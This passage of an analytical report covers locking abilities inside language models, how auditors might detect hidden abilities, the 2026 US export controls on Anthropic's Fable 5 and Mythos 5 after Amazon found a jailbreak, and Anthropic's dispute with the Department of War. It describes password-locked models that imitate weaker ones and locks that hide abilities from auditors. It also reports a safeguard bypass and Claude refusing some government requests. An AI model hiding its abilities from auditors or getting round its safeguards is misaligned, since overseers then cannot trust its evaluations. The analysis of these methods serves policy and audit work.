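Roland and colleagues do not know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They warn that a clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous ability overlaps with a useful one. Hacking is probably such a case, since AISI regards it as a by-product of better programming. The cybersecurity module was trained on research papers, and the tests measured how well the model predicted such text, so a model without that module might still be able to break into a network.

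### A version that never learned

In the third and most direct design, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all their data and some without documents related to biological threats. Their filter first searched for listed terms, such as "pathogen". The stricter version excluded every document with at least two listed terms, which removed 8% to 9% of the documents. In the milder version, another AI system reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless.

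The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on text about biological threats, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues caution that this is still not much training in absolute terms. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in a request. The team suggests using this weakness to control access, with a provider connecting a filtered model to a restricted database when a trusted user logs in. The control would then be on the database, once again outside the model.

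In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent figure was a thirtieth, a much weaker effect. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models, which is encouraging for developers who want to use them on commercial systems.

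The drawback is that a developer who wants five combinations of abilities has to train five models, while Roland and colleagues' method needs one training run.

The experiments used different tests, so their scores can't be compared with one another.

| Experiment | Model | Locked ability | With the key, part or data | Without it | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt and colleagues | Several, about 7 billion parameters | Coding, maths, exam questions, criticism of code | Close to the strong model it learned from | Imitates a weaker model | The locked abilities were themselves ordinary ones |
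| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 billion | Medical answers | 92.5, graded by GPT-4 (81.2 before training) | Refuses | General exam score fell from 65.2 to 63.9 |
| El Feghali and colleagues | 180 million | Invented biographies | 100% recalled | 0% | About 6% more training needed for the same general score |
| El Feghali and colleagues | 650 million | Following instructions | Wins over 85% of comparisons | Wins about 15% | Public model designed to stay as it was |
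| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Keeps its biology | More errors on biology than models trained without biology articles | Like losing 5% to 6% of the training |
| Roland and colleagues | 26 million | Topics of children's stories | Compute ratio 0.95 | 0.61 for one removed topic | 0.94 on all other stories |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Knowledge related to biological threats | Just over 50% on a multiple-choice test (guessing gives 25%) | No better than chance on a stricter test | No loss found |
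| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Clearly better than the filtered model | About chance on two medical exams | No noticeable loss, even in biology |

None of these experiments did much harm to the model's ordinary abilities, so harm to the public model is not a strong argument against locks. It is less certain that locks will last. Removing the restricted ability, or never teaching it, has held up much better than a password, and the rearranging key has passed only a few tests on very small models.

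### Ranks of users

A lock can give users different levels of access without their knowledge. El Feghali and colleagues built a model with three private tiers above the public one. The first key unlocked German, the second added Turkish and the third added Spanish. A user in the first private tier would have had no sign that the two higher tiers existed.

Many uses of such ranks are harmless. A company might want its assistant to discuss salaries with the payroll office but not with interns. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) builds the permission check into the model, so its answer depends on the user's permissions and the knowledge the question calls for. In *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Sun and colleagues steer a model's internal activity according to the user's permission class. This cut violations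 by up to 86.5%, which left about one in seven even in the best case.

The political danger is greatest when users with lower access get worse answers instead of a refusal. Suppose a ministry has a model that excels at tracing payments through company accounts, while the public version imitates a weaker model at that task. A newspaper that tried the public version on leaked accounts would conclude that AI was not yet good enough for the job, so it would not ask for access. A lock like Liu and colleagues' would refuse the request, and the newspaper could at least complain.

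None of these methods depends on the locked subject being dangerous. Roland and colleagues, for example, locked stories about alien encounters. A government that wanted a model to know nothing about a massacre could have the developer filter it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on precise facts, which such a censor would want to remove, than on general attitudes. A user could still paste in a document about the massacre and ask questions about it, but would first have to know that the document existed and have a copy.

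### Who holds the key

A key is much easier to steal than a model. El Feghali and colleagues calculate that the key to a model with 100 billion parameters would take up about 266 kilobytes, less than many photographs. Everyone in a tier would use the same key, so a leaked copy would not reveal who had leaked it. If the weights were already public, the developer could not change the lock on copies that people had downloaded, so one leak would release the ability permanently.

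A government could also order a developer to hand over the key to a locked capability, which would be much quicker than building an equally capable model. Or it could require the developer to add an ability that only the state could unlock. Users might never notice, because the public model would work as before.

Governments already have their own versions of models. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies that Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector, called "custom-built" (Nextgov/FCW, *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, 2025). Anthropic said that agencies were already using them and that only people working in classified settings had access (Washington Times, 2025). According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, they "refuse less when engaging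 with classified information" and better understand intelligence and defence documents. The government version therefore differs in ability as well as in what it refuses.

There is a good reason for this, since an intelligence analyst has to read secret documents and could not use a model that treated every one as a leak. Anthropic also announced the models publicly and says they went through the same safety testing as its other models. But outsiders cannot tell from the announcement whether the models are also less likely to refuse other requests, such as help with surveillance of journalists. The extent of such differences became a public dispute when the Pentagon later demanded that Anthropic permit all lawful uses.

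### How an outsider could check

Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish having an ability from exhibiting it. A model that fails a test may still have the ability, because an untried prompt might bring it out. They compare a developer hiding abilities from auditors to Volkswagen, which hid its cars' high emissions.

An auditor with a copy of the weights can better detect a locked ability by training the model on the suspect task. If it improves far faster than a similar model that never had the ability, the ability was probably already there. This test would expose most password locks, but it would have missed El Feghali and colleagues' hidden biographies, because their model learned them no faster than models that had never seen them. A lock strong enough to stop someone who steals the weights can therefore also hide the ability from an auditor.

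El Feghali and colleagues' private training left statistical traces in the movable parameters, and a simple test could partly identify them. An auditor might use such traces to establish that a model contains a lock, without learning what the lock hides. The team considers the traces a security flaw and wants to reduce them, which would remove this clue too.

Outside testing alone is therefore not enough, and the developer would also have to disclose what it had locked. A useful register would list every version and key, the abilities each one unlocks, who holds it and who approved it. An auditor sworn to secrecy could then put the same questions to every version and publish how the versions differed on each subject, but not their answers. For Claude Gov, the questions might cover classified documents, weapons, surveillance and political persuasion. If the government version refused less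 often only on classified documents, the difference would match Anthropic's explanation.

A developer could leave a key off a register. To look for an omitted key, the auditor would need the training code and data, and would have to rerun enough of the training to confirm that they produced the finished model. Some of this material could not be public. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the documents they had filtered out, as a precaution against misuse.

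Users of an open-weight model could compare their file's digital fingerprint with that of the file the auditor examined. Users of an online service have no file to compare, so the auditor would have to sample the provider's records to see which version each group of customers received. The auditor would have to keep sampling because the provider could change the settings between requests.

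## How the US government took a hand in model releases in 2026

Within hours, a provider can change which customers get which model, so anyone who can give the provider orders has that power too. The US government first used this power against a leading AI model in June 2026. That month it made Anthropic withdraw two models, decided who would regain access to one of them first, and asked OpenAI to hold back a third. Ten days before the first of these steps, President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models.

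### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave federal agencies 60 days to set up the National Security Agency's (NSA's) classified hacking test and the voluntary 30-day government preview of "covered frontier models". Trusted partners get early access in order to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but the order does not define these partners or set out how to apply.

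Agencies must also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". The order does not specify whether a community bank that wants early access qualifies or whom it should ask. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model either. One reason to keep that threshold classified is that a developer that knew the exact test could train a model to score just below it, but this reason does not apply to the rules for choosing partners.

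Under one clause of the order, nothing in the section on model releases authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and the order invokes none. But the clause limits only what that section authorises. Another clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department has long had the power to license exports.

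### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Amazon's researchers soon found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass on 11 June during a White House call about something else. Officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

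At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to provide either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" wherever located. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in News Times, quotes the letter.

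Under the export regulations, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered many people living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at login, so serving any user might have broken the law. By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had turned off both models for everyone.

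Axios noted that Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries. The order's main new effect was therefore on allies and on foreigners living in the United States. Americans also lost access because Anthropic could not distinguish them from other users.

### Two accounts of the bypass

Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* gives the government's side. Sacks said the jailbreak got past the guardrails that separate Fable from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. When Amodei would not fix it or withdraw the model, officials "reluctantly" imposed the controls, intending to lift them after a fix. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. Another source said Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and that a fix or a pause would have prevented the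 order. Officials said they did not restrict other companies' models because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

The security agencies also had an older complaint about access to the earlier Mythos model. They had approved 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Some reports identified it as SK Telecom, which said the suspicion had no basis. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

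Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that officials had given the company only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the bypass technique was to ask Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix any flaws, and it had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. A source at the company told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and would not describe the threat. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to every bypass, so the same standard would stop all new releases. Through a source, the company also said it had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company's access when the government asked.

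Anthropic later reported that in its own tests, three other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

Neither Anthropic nor the government disputes that Amazon got past a safeguard or that Anthropic kept the models online after officials asked it to remove them. They disagree about how much warning Anthropic had and how dangerous the bypass was. Of the two, only Anthropic has published evidence about the danger, but it chose the tests and had a strong interest in the result. An independent laboratory could check its claim by running Amazon's prompts on the models Anthropic named.

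Officials also gave different conditions for ending the ban, only one of which Anthropic could meet itself. Sacks wanted Anthropic to fix the bypass. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security.

### Access returns

By 16 June, talks in Washington had ended without an agreement. Two days later, four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick a list of questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard, what would have to change before access was restored, and who would decide.

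On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex to a new letter, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list included more than 100 US institutions, among them companies and government agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if the government trusted the vetting of users more than Fable's filters.

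Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. He cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that a controlled product reaches someone who should not have it, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic's new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to new models, prompt warnings about serious bypasses and "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research. DW reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included proactively finding and addressing security risks. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after going offline.

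### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the preview, which began on 26 June, included around 20 organisations.

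It is unclear whether OpenAI or the government chose the customers. OpenAI described a small group "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that the company chose them and then gave the government their names. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), citing a report in The Information, says that the administration approved customers case by case, under undisclosed criteria. DW reports that OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

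On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission for a general release. A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the executive order's clause on licensing.

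The official was right about the law, since no one has pointed to a rule that OpenAI would have broken by launching on its original date. But OpenAI had just seen the government make a competitor withdraw its two best models. A person familiar with the Anthropic case had predicted the result to Axios: "Companies will not screw with the White House." The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a de facto preapproval regime, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reached the same conclusion. Neither has evidence that anyone threatened OpenAI, and both infer the pressure from the timing. OpenAI's stated objection to the process makes that inference more plausible.

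A request is also harder to challenge than an order. Lutnick's letter cited legal powers, which a judge could in principle review. A customer who had to wait for GPT-5.6 could object only to OpenAI's decision, and OpenAI was free to delay its own product.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department confidentially tells a single company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation usual for a new regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, with particular buyers in mind. No earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

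Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Lutnick cited. Section 744.22 of the export regulations concerns military-intelligence uses by parties from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. That makes it a strange basis for cutting off Canadian civilians, and Lutnick did not say which military-intelligence uses worried him. The second provision, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The four members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process they said the act required.

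Even if the models were technology that Commerce could control, the department would have to show that letting a foreigner use one is an export. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. An engineer in Texas may need a licence to give a French colleague the plans for a controlled device, even if the plans never leave the building.

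It is less clear what Anthropic releases to someone who asks Fable a question. Rozenshtein considers the model's weights the clearest example of a controllable technology, but ordinary users never receive them. A rule limited to the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some who might be needed to fix a bypass.

A second possibility is that the models' answers are the controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might qualify. This theory could support a ban on certain answers, but Lutnick's letter named the models. The *Harvard Law Review* essay also argues that he could not treat answers that did not exist yet as something Anthropic had already released.

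In a 2016 rule, the Commerce Department said that "theoretical or potential access" to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations. A Fable user sends text and gets text back, much like a customer of any other online service.

Commerce could reply that access to a model is equivalent to release because users can copy the model through distillation. Harvard's essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, even though someone can laboriously work backwards from it to the source code. Distillation is also a poor justification for so broad a ban, because it takes thousands or millions of exchanges, and ordinary uses, such as an accountant asking about a spreadsheet, do not involve copying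 the model.

The essay suggests that Anthropic might also have relied on an exception for software that a company has already distributed widely. That argument would have been awkward to combine with the previous one, because if users never receive the model, Anthropic would struggle to claim to have distributed it to them.

Lawyers differed on how strong the government's position was. Rozenshtein, writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Bullock also noted that courts have given published code constitutional protection.

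The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to close part of this gap. The act would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled US technology. Its passage suggests that many members doubted whether existing law already covered such use, though a court could still find that it did. The act would settle whether remote use can count as an export, but not whether a particular model is dangerous enough to control, which was the main factual dispute in June.

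Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, also points out the irony that the government applied export law, which was written for things that cross borders, to two models whose weights had stayed in the United States. It has not restricted open models, whose weights do cross borders, because it could not contain them once published.

### Why no court decided

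Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, brought the first challenge when it sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws.

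Legion had to argue about the government's powers because the act leaves few other grounds for a challenge. Decisions made under the act are exempt from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge a federal agency. That statute lets a judge overturn a decision that is arbitrary or ignores the evidence. In an export case, a challenger generally has to show that the government violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded what Congress allowed, and it is hard to win on the claim that it exceeded what Congress allowed. A court could have ruled on whether using Fable is an export, but it would probably not have decided whether Amazon's bypass justified the ban.

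Seven days after Legion sued, Lutnick withdrew the controls, and the company dropped its case. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, describes the dismissal as following the return of access. With access restored, Legion had little to gain from a ruling on a cancelled order. The government can therefore use the same legal theory again, still untested in court. A ban of two or three weeks can seriously damage a business and still end before a judge reaches the main legal question.

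### An unpublished framework

In July, the government seemed to take a larger part in choosing who got early access to new models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cites two people who said officials were deciding which companies and other organizations could use the newest models. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had made those choices through Project Glasswing and Daybreak. A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases.

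On 4 August, the administration presented its review framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies, which agreed to it. The administration did not publish the framework, so outsiders know about it mostly from people who spoke to reporters. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework applies to closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present a national security risk, but that it does not clearly define either condition. Developers should submit nearly finished models, which stay in secure facilities during the review. Even the developer's own employees would have limited access to them.

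That last rule could reduce a risk that most release policies don't cover, since a company can use a dangerous model internally for months before selling it. The rule also gives the reviewers some power over the company's own research.

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that open-weight models are exempt. The exemption spares smaller developers a review, but some of them fear that customers will prefer models that appear to have the government's approval. It also covers the Chinese open models that most worry officials in Washington.

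Critics from different political camps objected to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the administration to publish the framework. It was still secret on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). It was also still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covered.

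Businesses still wanted to be on the partner list. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggested that membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". A place on the list gives a software company a head start and may reassure customers. A company that cannot find out how to join has reason to hire someone who knows the officials in charge.

On 29 September, President Trump and AI companies also signed a public set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal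 controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know the standards. An audit of a company's controls would not show whether officials had chosen trusted partners fairly.

In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement on 5 December, they did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

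The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for disclosing such discoveries carefully but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that they will stay in one country or a few laboratories. The companies' reply suggests that a large developer can still resist a request in public, although the companies may have agreed to more in private.

### The signs of political control

Three of the four warning signs are well documented.

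| Sign | Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 preview | Trusted-partner list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on who someone is | Yes: nationality, then a list of named organisations | Yes: about 20 organisations | Yes: chosen organisations |
| Secret criteria | Lutnick gave no reason or standard in the June order | None published | None published |
| No independent appeal | Licence applications went to the department that had issued the order; courts had little room to review it | None announced | None announced |
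| Leverage in an unrelated dispute | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |

No published letter includes a request that Anthropic give way in its separate dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Such a request would be the sign that reveals the most about motive. The promises Anthropic made before its models returned concerned testing, bypasses and security research, all of which relate to the risk that officials had cited.

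People who suspect retaliation rely on that dispute and on what officials said. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* quotes one official complaining, "They screwed us." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability. These facts show that some officials disliked the company and that the government treated it differently from its competitors, but not that Lutnick signed the letter to retaliate.

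Other facts suggest that the ban was not retaliation. The warning came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had little to gain from a shutdown. The government also sought limits on OpenAI's model within two weeks, and it lifted the ban on Anthropic once the company had blocked the technique. An administration that wanted to punish Anthropic could have kept the ban longer. The most likely explanation is that officials were genuinely alarmed and that their distrust of Anthropic made them less willing to accept its assurances. Internal messages from 11 and 12 June could confirm or refute this, but none are public.

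The partner list could also be used to favor one political party. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election but excludes the Democratic National Committee. With the list and the criteria secret, the Democrats might never learn that the Republicans had access. The Center presents no evidence that this has happened, and it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

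### What allies could use

The order of 12 June showed allied governments that they could lose access to an American model in an evening. Many of the 111 organisations that the US government had approved to use the earlier Mythos model were abroad, and the order made no exception for friendly countries. At the G7 summit five days later, Amodei urged leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation. Access to Mythos 5 partly resumed on 26 June for American institutions, and European officials told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington.

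Foreign partners did not regain their earlier position when the controls ended. On 30 June, when Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve them, it said it was still coordinating with the government on extending Mythos 5 to the rest of Glasswing's members in the US and abroad. A hospital network in Germany, for example, could therefore have been waiting for American officials' approval even though no published rule required it.

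In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US officials review new models before Britain's AISI tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The reason quoted in the article was "Because they're American companies". The wait would do little harm if it were short and AISI still had time to test before release, but a long wait would weaken one of the few public sources of evidence about what these models can do, including evidence that supports restricting them. In October, Conner asked whether the secret framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments at all. AISI published tests of OpenAI's newest models in December, so it had not lost access altogether, but its results do not show how long it had to wait.

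## Whether a company may limit what a government does with its model

When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic had already been in court for three months with the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. Anthropic had refused to let the department use its Claude models for two purposes, and the department responded by declaring the company a risk to its supply chain. Two courts have ruled on that declaration, one for Anthropic and one for the department.

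### The contract and the two refusals

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's usage policy for the department's work allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose a target and launch a strike by itself.

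In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

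Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's term. He threatened to designate it a supply chain risk if it refused, and raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Hegseth was thus threatening to treat Anthropic as both too dangerous to use and essential.

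Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Yet on 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on a new contract.

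### What a supplier can do to an installed model

Michael's four-page memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the department had crossed one of the company's red lines. If Anthropic could do that, the department would have had a strong reason to remove Claude, whatever it thought of the company's opinions.

The evidence showed that once Anthropic delivers a model to the department or a contractor, it cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov, the government-only version, has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The two limits on use are contract terms that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in San Francisco, noted that the government had offered no evidence to the contrary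 and had then changed its argument. Michael warned in a declaration on 17 March that Anthropic could shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risks of new versions.

A supplier has power over the model before delivery because it decides what to train the model to refuse. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem. An unchanging installed copy protects the department from a sudden shutdown, but it goes out of date, so the department eventually has to accept a new version or find another supplier.

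The department and its cloud providers test each new version before they approve it, using prompts that resemble its intended uses. Lin found no evidence that these tests were inadequate. The government could have made a stronger argument from the experiments with password-locked models, which suggest that ordinary tests may miss a behaviour that needs a secret trigger. Its lawyers came close to this argument when they called AI models too "staggeringly enormous and opaque" to evaluate like hardware (Huamani, 2026). But tests could miss such behaviour in any developer's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than the others, so the argument supports stricter testing of all suppliers rather than the exclusion of one.

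The only concern specific to Anthropic was trust. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic took no action to stop this use, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company did not object to it. A commander might still worry about whether such a supplier would cooperate in future, but that worry does not involve a hidden switch.

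### The San Francisco ruling

On 27 August, Lin ruled on Trump's and Hegseth's announcements and on the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a law about national security systems. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Hegseth had denounced the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo said the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two limits had been in place for two years without anyone in the department calling them a security risk.

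Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's measures, the government had to prove that it would have taken them anyway. Lin found that it had not proved this. The measures covered agencies with no national security role and private deals unrelated to the military, so a fear of sabotaged military software could not explain them. The government had also kept working with Anthropic despite the alleged risk of sabotage, and by April, according to news reports, the National Security Agency was deploying the company's Mythos model.

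Lin also found that the department had denied Anthropic due process by not telling it the basis for the designation or letting it respond beforehand. Given the chance to respond, Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake about shutting Claude off during an operation.

The designation also failed under § 3252. The law concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. Lin took this to mean covert acts rather than open disagreement over a contract. Hegseth had not explained why milder measures would not work. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, not from the intelligence official named in the department's rules. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban military contractors from all business with Anthropic.

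Lin cancelled the designation and the wider bans. *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026) notes that her order still lets the department decline Anthropic's products or switch to another provider by lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The second designation rested on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, may review decisions under that section. In April the court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military AI purchases during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

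On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The decision rests largely on a definition broader than the one in § 3252. It covers "any person", not only an adversary, who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. According to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arrange or control, and "deny" to mean decline to allow. On this reading, a company that trains its model to refuse a task is a supply chain risk even if its motives are good.

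The majority accepted that Anthropic could not access a model once it was installed. But Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and the majority wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). Claude had already refused some government requests, and the dispute over the operation abroad had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. The majority therefore thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might alter the model's design in ways that limited its use. They also allowed Hegseth to make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

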